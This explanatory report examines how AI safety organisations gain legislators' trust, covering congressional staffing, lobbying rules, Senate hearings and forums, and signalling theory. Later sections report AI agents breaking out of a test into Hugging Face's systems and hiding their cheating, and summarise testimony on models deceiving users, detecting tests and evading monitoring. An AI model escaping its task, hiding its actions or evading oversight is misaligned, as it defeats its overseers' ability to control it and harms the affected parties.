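# How AI safety groups become trusted sources for legislators, journalists and the public

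## What a trusted source is, and who wants to be one

AI safety organisations exist mainly to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some do research or test AI models; others work on policy or campaign. The harms they worry about range from criminals using a model to build weapons to a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The organisations cannot pass laws and mostly cannot tell AI companies what to do, so they try to reach the people who can. Many want to be the source that a legislator or journalist rings first when AI comes up. Most of this work has taken place in the United States and the United Kingdom since 2023.

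### Why legislators need outside help

A member of the US House of Representatives with no technical training may have to take a position on an AI bill. In December 2021, the law allowed each member 18 permanent and four additional employees, according to the House Office of Inspector General's *Feasibility of Adjusting Statutory Limit on Number of Employees of Member Office* (2021). On average, about seven of them worked in the member's home district, largely on constituents' problems. Even with every post filled, that left about 15 people in Washington, including schedulers and press staff, for everything Congress voted on.

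They are also short of time. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reported that 81% of senior staffers surveyed in late 2023 felt overwhelmed by the demands of their jobs. (A staffer is an employee of a legislator or committee who gathers information, arranges meetings and drafts text.) Only 138 people answered, 5% of those invited, so the figure is uncertain. In the same survey, the share of staffers who were "very satisfied" with the nonpartisan expertise available inside Congress rose to 32%, from only 12% a year earlier, The Fulcrum reported.

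Committee staff often evaluate technical information for Congress, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. But the Congressional Research Service's *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* shows that House staff have shifted over the decades from committees to members' personal offices. Fellowships fill a little of the gap. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 technologists who joined congressional offices in 2026, but Congress has 535 voting members, and AI was only one of the technologists' subjects.

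So an outsider who can explain a technical question quickly and correctly is useful. Citing scientific evidence may also help a bill pass. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, cites research in which behavioural-health bills that explicitly referred to such evidence were more than three times as likely to become law. This correlation may not be causal, since sponsors with better staff probably both cite more evidence and pass more bills.

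Outsiders face competition, much of it from Congress's own agencies. Associations Now's *Associations, Think Tanks Have a Leg Up in Advocacy Game* (2019) reports on a survey of 173 congressional staffers and federal employees. Ninety percent trusted the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, 88% trusted the Congressional Research Service, 79% trusted think tanks and 61% trusted lobbyists. The survey asked about political information in general, not AI, but the 18-point gap between think tanks and lobbyists is a good reason for a young organisation to prefer being called a think tank.

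### Signs of trust, and what they can show

A person or group has trusted-voice status when policymakers or journalists consult them repeatedly and are ready to rely on their factual claims. Nobody can observe that readiness directly, but several actions suggest it. A committee that invites a witness (someone who gives oral or written testimony) back has already had a chance to judge their first testimony. A staffer who calls a group unprompted has chosen it over many others. An office that sends out draft text for comment risks the recipient leaking it or campaigning against it. Officials who cite a group's work in a committee report or government paper tie their own names to its claims.

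None of this is conclusive. Calls and draft-sharing happen in private, and often the only reports of them come from groups whose reputations benefit. Committees choose some witnesses to represent one side of an argument. Staff also call people who agree with them, and those calls reflect shared aims more than respect for expertise.

Being heard, being believed and being followed are different things. Evaluators are organisations that test AI models or inspect their developers for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Suppose one tells a senator's aide that a new model can help an amateur break into a power company's network. The evaluator is heard if the aide takes the meeting, believed if the aide passes the claim to the senator as fact, and followed if the senator then backs a testing requirement she would not otherwise have supported.

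Any of these steps can fail. In survey results from the Public Affairs Council, an association of public-affairs professionals, 83% of congressional staffers thought their boss would probably meet a chief executive from the home district or state who came to Washington. But in the 2019 figures above, only 59% of respondents trusted individual businesses. A senator may also accept every word about the power company and still vote no because of jobs in her state. Sometimes she votes the way the group wanted for party reasons, and the group counts a success it had no part in.

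The political scientist John Wright held that access becomes influence when legislators adjust their beliefs because of what a lobbyist tells them. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't cover whether legislators act on those beliefs. Meeting records and witness lists can show that someone was heard. Evidence of belief has to come from what legislators later say or cite. Showing that they followed advice also requires some idea of what they would have done without it, and most claims of influence are weakest on this point.

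### Experts as a community

Political scientists have two accounts of how outside experts affect policy, which lead to different expectations for AI safety groups. The older one concerns the epistemic community, a network of experts with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Haas (1992) popularised the term in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and international policy. One case in that issue was the group of American arms-control specialists whose ideas shaped the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles.

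According to *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013), members of such a network share beliefs about cause and effect, and their policy goals must come from their expert knowledge. Advocacy networks start from shared values, and lobbying groups start from a fixed agenda. The experts lose their authority if policymakers suspect that the goals came first.

Cross also summarized earlier research on when these communities are persuasive. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) drew five conditions from that summary and checked whether they held for AI researchers and campaigners between 2013 and 2019.

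| Condition | Why it should help | Belfield's judgement in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and salient (it matters to voters or legislators compared with other issues) | Officials look for guidance on new or complex problems | Met, though the novelty would fade |
| The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them | They can reach the top and anticipate what others will do | Met, and access would probably last |
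| "Policy field coherence" | Respected numbers exist, and the experts' goals fit existing institutions | Largely met, but no data on the human cost of autonomous weapons |
| The policy process is at an early or technocratic phase | Setting the terms of a debate is easier than reversing a decision | Met, but later phases would be harder |
| The experts are credible and more cohesive than their rivals | Policymakers hear one confident message | Fairly well met, with future cohesion in doubt |

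If this account is right, AI safety groups are likely to do best early, while legislators are still unsure what the problem is, and on technical matters such as how to test a model. They are likely to lose influence once the parties take sides or prominent scientists contradict one another in public. The data condition seems hard for them to meet, because nobody can count past cases of a catastrophic loss of control, just as nobody could measure the harm from weapons that armies had not yet deployed. Evaluators can partly make up for this by measuring what a model does in tests.

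Belfield's fairly positive verdict may not apply to today's groups. He was writing about a much wider population, including Google engineers who protested against a military contract, and he attributed part of their success to bargaining power, because companies badly needed their labour. A nonprofit that briefs senators doesn't have that power. Today's groups may also not meet the requirement that goals follow from knowledge. Many AI safety organisations exist because their founders were already convinced of a particular danger, so a sceptical staffer can fairly ask whether the research could ever have led to the opposite conclusion.

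Cross reviews the theory's critics. David Toke and Ronald Krebs argued that scholars overstated experts' influence and took their access to power for granted. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop held that such experts end up bargaining in coalitions like everyone else. Cross replied that these communities vary in strength, and proposed internal cohesion as the main reason, a hypothesis for later research to test.

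### Lobbying as a subsidy

The second account tries to explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to buy votes or change minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argued that lobbyists mostly give legislators free help. A legislator cares about several issues and has limited staff time and information to divide among them. The lobbyist knows one issue well and donates analysis, political intelligence and labour. This help increases how much the legislator can do without changing what the legislator wants.

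Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours of staff time and spends ten on AI. A safety group then writes a speech that would have taken the office ten hours. Hall and Deardorff assume that an office with more resources divides them in the same proportions as before, so this one now acts as if it had 110 hours and spends 11 on AI and 99 on everything else. Nine of the ten donated hours end up going to other subjects. An office that already spent half its time on AI would have put five of them into AI, which is why a lobbyist should prefer the ally who already spends the largest share of time on the issue.

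Usually, though, an aide has to work with the group to use its help, for example to turn an idea into an amendment. The help then resembles a matching grant. If the group adds an hour for each hour the office spends on AI, the office gets twenty hours of work for ten of its own, and so has a reason to shift more of its time to AI.

If Hall and Deardorff's theory is right, groups will concentrate on their strongest and best-placed allies, especially committee leaders, and will mostly leave opponents and undecided members alone. Legislators will welcome like-minded groups that have no money or voters to offer, and will often contact them first. Persuasion will be worthwhile only when a legislator's preference is weak, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. Hall and Deardorff built the theory to fit earlier findings and offered no new data, so its agreement with those findings is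 weaker support than a successful prediction of new findings would be.

A small AI safety charity with no campaign money can become indispensable to a legislator's office by knowing the subject. But its good relations with that office may show only that the legislator was already worried about AI. Companies can also subsidise their own allies, with far more money.

The subsidy theory takes legislators' preferences as given, so it doesn't explain where the first allies come from. In 2023 few legislators had any settled view on advanced AI. The epistemic-community account fits that stage better, and the subsidy account fits the later one, when members have picked sides and need help drafting bills. One could tell which account applies by looking at who consults safety groups and when. If members of both parties change position after contact, experts are persuading them, but if the calls keep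 coming from the same few offices that had sponsored technology bills all along, those offices are receiving a subsidy.

### Who is competing for the role

Research centres offer explanation and analysis. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, was founded in 2016, and the Centre for the Governance of AI began at Oxford. Evaluators offer test results that legislators could not produce themselves. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI systems can complete, and Apollo Research in London looks for signs that models deceive their users.

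Policy advocates offer draft bills and help getting them passed. The student-founded group Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored a California AI safety bill in 2024. Public campaigns try to gather supporters and attract attention. PauseAI organises protests calling for a halt to the most advanced AI development, and the Future of Life Institute is best known for its open letters.

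The categories overlap. ControlAI, which started in London, campaigns in public and also holds briefings, which are usually private meetings where an outside group explains an issue to a legislator or staffer. The Center for AI Safety does research and, for a legal reason, has a separate sister organisation, the Action Fund.

### What US charities may say to a legislator

Most American research nonprofits are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. They may not take part in election campaigns and may do only limited lobbying (Chung, 2024, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). The IRS, the US tax authority, says that social welfare organisations under section 501(c)(4) may lobby as their sole activity. Many charities therefore have a 501(c)(4) sister organisation.

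By default, a charity's lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of its activities, a vague limit that the IRS judges by time, including volunteers' time, as well as money. Most charities can choose a numerical test instead. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* lists the limits, which start at 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its charitable purposes and fall in steps to 5% of further spending, with total lobbying capped at $1 million. A charity that spends $5 million a year may spend up to $400,000 of that on lobbying. Charities that exceed their limit pay a 25% tax on the excess and can lose their tax exemption if they overspend heavily across four years.

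Much of what an AI safety group tells legislators does not count as lobbying. Under the section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a conversation with a legislator is lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. Asking a legislator to support a bill therefore counts toward the limit on lobbying, while giving a talk on how AI models fail does not. A research report may even endorse a bill without counting as lobbying if it sets out the facts fully and fairly and does not urge readers to contact their legislators.

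A further exception covers technical advice that a committee requests in writing. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* adds that the request must come from the committee, not one member, and that the reply must be available to every member. The advice may include opinions if the committee asks for them or if they bear directly on its question. Testimony against a bill can therefore count toward the limit if a charity volunteers it, but not if a committee requested it. A staffer's friendly call does not qualify as a request, even if it is a good sign of trust.

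### From 2023 to December 2026

In March 2023, less than four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at one of many AI hearings Congress held between 2023 and 2026. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That November the British government held the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill that Encode and the Action Fund had co-sponsored, but a year later he signed a narrower law on transparency.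 During 2025 the British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names, and in December New York's governor signed a law on frontier AI, the most advanced models. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a comparable federal law.

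## Testimony: how witnesses are chosen and who has spoken on AI

Testimony is the best-documented way that outside experts reach legislators. Committees publish the names of their witnesses and most of what they say, so anyone can count the witnesses and check whether any come from AI safety organisations.

### From topic to transcript

Congressional committees hold hearings to gather views on legislation, oversee federal agencies, investigate events and, in the Senate, examine the president's nominees. The chair decides whether to hold a hearing and on what topic. Witnesses need an invitation, and committee staff look for candidates and often interview them before sending any, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). A safety group therefore usually has to convince a staffer first.

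Other members of the majority party can suggest witnesses, but the chair makes the final choice, as the political scientists Ban, Park and You note in *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023). Committees generally try to hear a range of views but are not required to.

Under a Senate rule that dates from 1970, a majority of the minority party's members on a committee can together demand at least one day of testimony from witnesses they choose. The House has a similar rule, which Davis (2013) describes in *House Committee Hearings*. Senators rarely invoke theirs. In the vast majority of hearings, the two sides negotiate and the majority invites some of the minority's choices, according to the Congressional Research Service's earlier guide to the Senate rule, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2015). Even when the minority does invoke the rule, the chair still sets the date, arranges the panels and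 may add more witnesses. A safety group can therefore approach either party's staff. If it testifies at the minority's request, though, members may see it as a partisan witness, which is awkward for a group that wants both parties to consult it.

The chair then sends the witness a formal letter stating the hearing's purpose, subject, date and any time limit. Staff sometimes meet the witness beforehand to explain the procedure. Most Senate committees require a written statement at least a day ahead. According to Heitshusen's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), staff also prepare briefing books for members, which can include witnesses' biographies, summaries of their statements and suggested questions. A clear written statement can therefore affect what senators ask, even if they haven't read it themselves.

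Witnesses usually sit together as a panel. Each summarizes their written statement, often in about five minutes, and then members question whichever witnesses they like. A chair may order the witnesses so that one can rebut another, or position a celebrity to attract cameras. Senate rules require the committee to publish a transcript or recording afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service. Committees can subpoena people who refuse to come, but most people accept the invitation because they want the publicity.

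Select committees in the British House of Commons begin more openly, with a call for written evidence that anyone may answer. They normally publish the submissions they accept. Members then invite some people to give oral evidence, mostly by answering questions. The committee later issues a report with recommendations, and by convention the government replies within about two months. A small British group can therefore put its case on the record without being invited to testify, and can later check whether its arguments appear in the report or the government's reply. American hearings often lead to no such reply.

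### Who gets the seats

Ban and colleagues assembled records of 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses, and sorted the witnesses into 18 types by the organisation they came from. They tested how committees choose witnesses only on the House's legislative hearings, which excludes oversight, investigative and nomination hearings. The first test compared hearings on a specific bill with hearings that had no bill attached, adjusting for the committee, the subject and the two-year Congress.

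| Type of witness | Share of all witnesses, 1960–2018 | Share when a House hearing has a bill attached |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 25.0% | Lower |
| State and local government | 10.6% | No clear difference |
| Congress and its support agencies | 9.8% | No clear difference |
| Membership associations | 9.4% | Higher |
| Corporations | 8.9% | Lower |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% | Lower |
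| Nonprofits | 7.5% | No clear difference |
| Trade associations | 6.5% | Higher |
| Labour unions | 2.3% | Higher |
| Nine smaller types | 11.6% | No clear difference |

Hearings on a bill also had more witnesses and a wider mix of witness types. To measure the mix, the researchers squared each type's share of the panel, added up the squares and subtracted the total from one. A panel of four scores 0 if all the witnesses are the same type and 0.75 if each is a different type.

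Ban and colleagues think that committees want different information at different stages. Before a chair has committed to a bill, members are still learning about the problem and want people who can analyse it. Once there is a bill, they want to know who will support or oppose it and how voters will react, and a union or a veterans' association can tell them that better than a professor. The data show who testified but not why, so this is an interpretation, though a sensible one.

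Word counts from House transcripts between 1997 and 2016 provide some evidence that researchers bring more analysis to their testimony. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of words associated with reasoning and with requests for information, and private citizens and religious representatives used the lowest. The gap between officials and private citizens was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. The measure is crude, since a witness can use many analytical words and still be wrong.

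The second test concerned divided government, when the president's party does not control the House. Officials' share of the witnesses at a hearing was then 2.6 percentage points lower, while the share from think tanks and universities, which averaged 9.3%, was about two points higher. The shift away from officials was most visible on subjects the president had stressed in State of the Union speeches. This fits the idea that a majority doesn't want the opposing party's administration explaining policy to it and looks for expertise elsewhere.

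In the third test, which had the most surprising result, committees that lost their in-house experts drew a smaller share of their witnesses from think tanks and universities, relative to other committees. Congress had its own experts on new technology in the Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until the new Republican majority in the House abolished it in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the office's two heaviest users, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, with the other House committees over the three Congresses before the change and the three from it onwards. The two groups had followed similar trends before the office closed, but the heavy users' share then dropped by at least 24% relative to the others, from an average of 7.3%, and stayed down.

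They attribute this to the expertise it takes to find a good scientific witness. The office's staff had known which researchers to trust and had helped committees sort through competing opinions. The same reforms cut committee staff, so few people were left to look for witnesses. The affected group included only two committees, so anything else that happened to them in 1995 could have contributed to the result. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a Congress short of expertise will automatically turn to outsiders.

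### When a safety group can expect a call

These findings suggest that AI safety organisations have the best chance of being invited to testify when no bill exists yet, as the epistemic-community account would also predict. Much depends on how staff classify them. An evaluator that publishes test results looks like a research body, and research bodies have better prospects while a committee is still learning about an issue. A campaigning nonprofit belongs to a category for which Ban and colleagues found no difference between the two stages. Once a committee takes up a bill, staff have more use for groups with members, and most safety organisations have few. A safety group may then do better to ally with a union or parents' association than to seek its own invitation.

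Divided government should help a little, but two extra witnesses in every hundred is too small a gain to plan around, and Republicans have held the presidency and both chambers since January 2025. A chair who disagrees with a president of the same party has a similar reason to look for experts outside the administration, and a Republican chair did so in 2026.

The 1995 result is the most relevant to what a group can do for itself. If staff lack the time or knowledge to search for witnesses, they will probably call people they have already met. A group that has explained its work to a committee's staff, and can tell them in advance what its expert would say to the members, has done part of the search for them. Hall and Deardorff described this kind of free help as a subsidy.

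This evidence is limited because the data end in 2018, before ChatGPT's release, and the tests exclude the Senate, where the best-known AI hearings took place.

### Six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, held six hearings on the oversight of AI over two years. Senators questioned Sam Altman at the first, in May 2023. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all 15 hours of testimony and concluded that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

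The industry's share of witnesses depends on how one counts. In the text, Leach puts the number of witnesses at 21 in one place and at 16, ten of them from industry, in another. The appendix lists 21 people and labels eight of them only as technology industry, including Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Microsoft's Brad Smith. Five more had a second label or a past job in the industry, including Helen Toner, a Georgetown researcher formerly on OpenAI's board. The share was therefore 38% on a narrow count and 62% on a broad one. The broad count includes William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google. They testified at a hearing on "insiders' perspectives", and it seems odd to treat former employees there as the industry's representatives.

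The appendix lists no one as affiliated with an AI safety organisation. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two eminent computer scientists who had signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause, appeared as professors. So in 2023, warnings about advanced AI reached this subcommittee through universities and companies.

Leach grouped the testimony into themes and found three recurring beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it to protect American values. Leach argues that senators picked these up from the industry and dropped the qualifications. For example, Altman said at the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses.

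Other examples fit this story less well. Leach quotes Nvidia's William Dally saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle and Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got it from Dally. Russell, who wanted a pause, also gave the most extravagant estimate of AI's benefits that Leach quotes, a cash value of at least $14 quadrillion. Collecting similar statements from witnesses and senators can show that they shared a way of talking, but showing that the witnesses caused it would require knowing what the senators believed beforehand.

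The most telling example for safety groups is Blumenthal's response to calls for a pause. As chair of the relevant subcommittee, he acknowledged that experts had called for one but said he didn't think it was going to happen. Their idea had reached him, and he dismissed it as unrealistic without disputing the danger.

### The Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were not enough for AI. Between September and December 2023, he and three other senators instead held nine private "AI Insight Forums" with 165 guests in all (Lazzaro, 2023, *2023's most pleasant surprise*).

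The first forum, whose guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Altman, drew the most criticism. Several senators and AI policy experts had reservations about the large technology presence and the private setting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*. Lazzaro wrote that only technology executives were invited, but VentureBeat also listed union, film-industry and civil-rights leaders. Later forums had a wider mix of guests. Of the first 108 guests, 44 (about 41%) came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities, according to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023). In the hearing records that Ban and colleagues compiled, corporations, trade associations and agricultural groups together supplied about 17% of witnesses. The comparison is rough because federal officials fill a quarter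 of the seats at ordinary hearings, while the forums were mainly for people outside government.

This time, safety organisations were included. VentureBeat reported that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute attended the second forum, along with the investor Marc Andreessen. The eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", had 17 guests, including Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also sent people.

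Schumer opened that session by giving each guest up to 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a catastrophe from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Bourgon put it somewhere in the double digits. Russell rejected the question, saying that people had to decide the outcome and were not just predicting the weather. He told Miller that several guests answered zero and that they were almost exactly the people with money at stake. That's a fair point, but a similar one applies to Bourgon, whose organisation would have little reason to exist if the answer were zero. A senator trying to learn which experts to believe would have heard answers that one might have guessed from each guest's employer.

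People disagree about whether the privacy helped. Mike Capps, a software executive who attended the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that without cameras no senator was trying to get a moment on television, and that the senators who came asked well-informed questions. He also saw around 80 staffers taking notes. Those staffers may have been the most valuable part of the audience for a safety group, since staff would do much of the later work. The day before the first forum, Axios (2023) predicted that anything substantive would happen among the staff of key lawmakers on the committees.

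The four hosts later published their policy priorities in the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, and wrote that the forums had "helped inform" it. That is weak evidence that any one guest had influence, because more than 150 people gave advice, much of it contradictory, and almost any roadmap would have matched some of it. After the last session, Schumer's co-host Mike Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in. Schumer had promised legislation within months, but no general federal law on advanced AI had followed by December 2026.

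### Autumn 2026

An accident in July 2026 changed who was invited to testify. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models. On 26 August the nonprofit evaluator METR published an independent assessment of what the agents had done. Two METR staff members had worked on the assessment with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

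Legislators soon wanted to hear from the people who had investigated. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, arranged a private one-hour briefing for colleagues of both parties on 16 September. The announced speakers were the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on the investigation, and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Three years earlier, executives from those companies were the main attraction at Schumer's first forum. But Schumer was majority leader and ran a series for the whole Senate. Sanders was already one of the industry's best-known critics and was unlikely to choose a neutral panel.

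The events leading to the public hearing of 30 September are easier to trace. On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman a six-page letter opening an investigation. In it he cited METR's published assessment, as MeriTalk reported in *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. He also quoted three Anthropic researchers who had warned that week of a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, according to Common Dreams in *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. Hawley then asked METR to testify, and its president, Chris Painter, did so at the hearing three weeks after the letter.

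Hawley went further than METR's findings when he wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. METR had mainly examined one week in July and had not determined when OpenAI found out. Hawley acknowledged that the assessment was limited, and other evidence may support his claim. But a group that wants legislators to rely on its findings has little control over the claims they add to them.

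Hawley also invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only on the Friday before a Wednesday hearing, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). OpenAI gave up little by missing the hearing because it could already make its case to legislators in private.

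Five witnesses appeared, three of them from AI safety organisations and none from an AI developer. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Roll Call and Liu, 2026) reported most of the witnesses' requests, and *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) described Painter's.

| Witness | Organisation | What the witness asked for |
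|---|---|---|
| Chris Painter | METR, an evaluator | More public information about AI capabilities, safeguards and incidents |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo Research, an evaluator | Compulsory evaluations by embedded testers during development and internal use; models whose reasoning people can still read |
| Paul Ohm | Georgetown University, law | Strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness, when agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure |
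| Kurt Gaudette | Dragos, an industrial security firm | Updated rules for sharing information about attacks, and a clear federal contact for utilities |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit | Far more transparency from AI companies, and less computing power for automating AI research |

Painter mostly supplied facts. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do. He told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 found a shared message board and that around 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents then spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on a test. Gaudette also gave a concrete example, describing an attacker who used AI against a water utility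 in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

Hobbhahn said that researchers already see models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals, and he forecast that leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked him how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people couldn't follow. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He explained that a year earlier, researchers had found one OpenAI model reasoning in something that wasn't entirely English and that they couldn't fully understand.

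### Kokotajlo's testimony

Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, told the subcommittee that he had resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He published his five-minute speech as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026).

He said that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to reach superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at virtually everything) by having AI do the research that produces better AI. He gave about a 50% chance that they would automate this research by the end of 2028. He said they would then run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the group that attacked Hugging Face, and the humans in charge would be like a company's board of directors, relying on explanations that the AI systems had written.

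That would be tolerable if people could tell when the systems were misbehaving, but Kokotajlo expects this to get harder. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. The written reasoning that developers now read for signs of trouble is becoming less informative, and models are getting good enough at hacking to tamper with the records. If this is right, an AI system with goals of its own could help build its successors without anybody noticing.

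The Hugging Face incident supports part of this. The agents knowingly went outside their task and tried to hide what they had done. Yet investigators reconstructed much of what had happened within weeks, and METR described the falsified records it found as small in scale. Kokotajlo's fear concerns much more capable systems a year or two later, which the incident can at best illustrate. He relied partly on a recent public statement by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who admitted to barely looking at raw code any more. This was a good choice because senators could not easily dismiss Selsam as an outsider with a cause.

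Kokotajlo made two requests, and transparency was by far the easier to grant. He complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents, and for just six days. He compared this to inspecting Jurassic Park after one death without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. His second request was that companies put less computing power into AI research and development. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of theirs for this, and suggested cutting that to something like 10%, which would leave the rest for customers and safety research. He said a promised slowdown could be verified by checking that progress towards automated research had visibly slowed.

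### Are hearings theatre?

Hawley had made up his mind before the hearing. The day before, he had published an article in the *Washington Post* announcing a bill to make companies liable for agents they design recklessly. At the hearing he promoted the bill and said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, which was the main subject of Kokotajlo's testimony. He said he wanted to discuss accountability "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world", as MeriTalk reported in *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Krishnan summed up the day as a contest between Hawley's liability rules and the voluntary commitments that the White House and industry preferred, neither of which Kokotajlo had asked for.

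Other senators also kept to positions they probably already held. Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst talked about staying ahead of China. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Before the hearing, Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) had dismissed Hawley's investigation as a "mild concession" to public anger at the industry. Ban and colleagues acknowledge that committees use hearings to promote partisan agendas, so a witness shouldn't be expected to change a chair's mind in five minutes.

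The objection applies most to the chair, who picks the witnesses and knows roughly what they will say. It applies less to everyone else in the room, who can still learn from a mostly scripted hearing. Several senators backed Painter's call for public reporting of AI incidents. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, questioned the witnesses about incident reporting and transparency, although most other Republicans on the panel wanted to talk about China. Hobbhahn gave a specific and alarming fact in answer to Gallego's question. Ban and colleagues also cite older case studies in which information from hearings changed the content of bills.

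An invitation also helps the witness in other ways. METR published Painter's written statement in full, and Kokotajlo posted his speech and a recording, so reporters and other legislators' staff can quote their Senate testimony. Preparing for a hearing puts a group in touch with committee staff, who may contact it again. For an American charity, testimony given at a committee's written request can be exempt from its lobbying limit.

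One invitation is harder to interpret as a sign of trust. A single chair, who was already angry with OpenAI and disagreed with most of his party on regulation, largely chose the 30 September panel. The panel also followed an incident that METR had investigated and almost nobody else outside OpenAI could describe. By comparison, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a large Washington think tank, says in *Congressional Testimony* that its experts take part in dozens of hearings a year. It would be better evidence of trust if several chairs, including some who disagree with the safety groups, invited them in a month when AI is not in the headlines.

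## Why some warnings are believed

When Kokotajlo told senators there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate their research by the end of 2028, nobody in the room could check the figure. METR could study records of what OpenAI's agents had done in July, but no such records exist for a forecast. A legislator who hears a forecast like Kokotajlo's mostly has to judge the person making it, by considering what they are in a position to know and whether they would say the same thing if it were false.

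### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled how much a listener can learn from such statements. The speaker knows something the listener doesn't, the listener makes the decision, and both care about the result. If they want the same thing, the speaker can tell the whole truth and be believed. If they want exactly opposite things, the listener learns nothing (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture). If their interests partly align, the speaker can credibly report only a rough range.

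Suppose the danger from some AI system lies on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. A senator wants the strictness of her rule to match the danger exactly. Her adviser knows the true level but always wants a rule ten points stricter. She can't take his numbers at face value, because he would then add ten to each. But she can believe him if he says only whether the danger is "low", meaning below 30, or "high". She then sets the rule at the middle of the range he reports, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high".

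Suppose an adviser knows that the danger is 25 and wants a rule of 35. If he tells the truth, the senator will set the rule at 15, whereas a false alarm would lead the senator to set it at 65. He tells the truth because 15 is closer to 35. He can credibly say only whether the danger is low or high, and he could not credibly say even that if he wanted rules 25 or more points stricter than the senator did.

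AI safety groups are often in this adviser's position. A staffer who suspects that a group would favour strict rules at almost any level of danger has a reason to discount its warnings, even honest ones. Companies that want lighter rules have the same problem when they offer reassurance.

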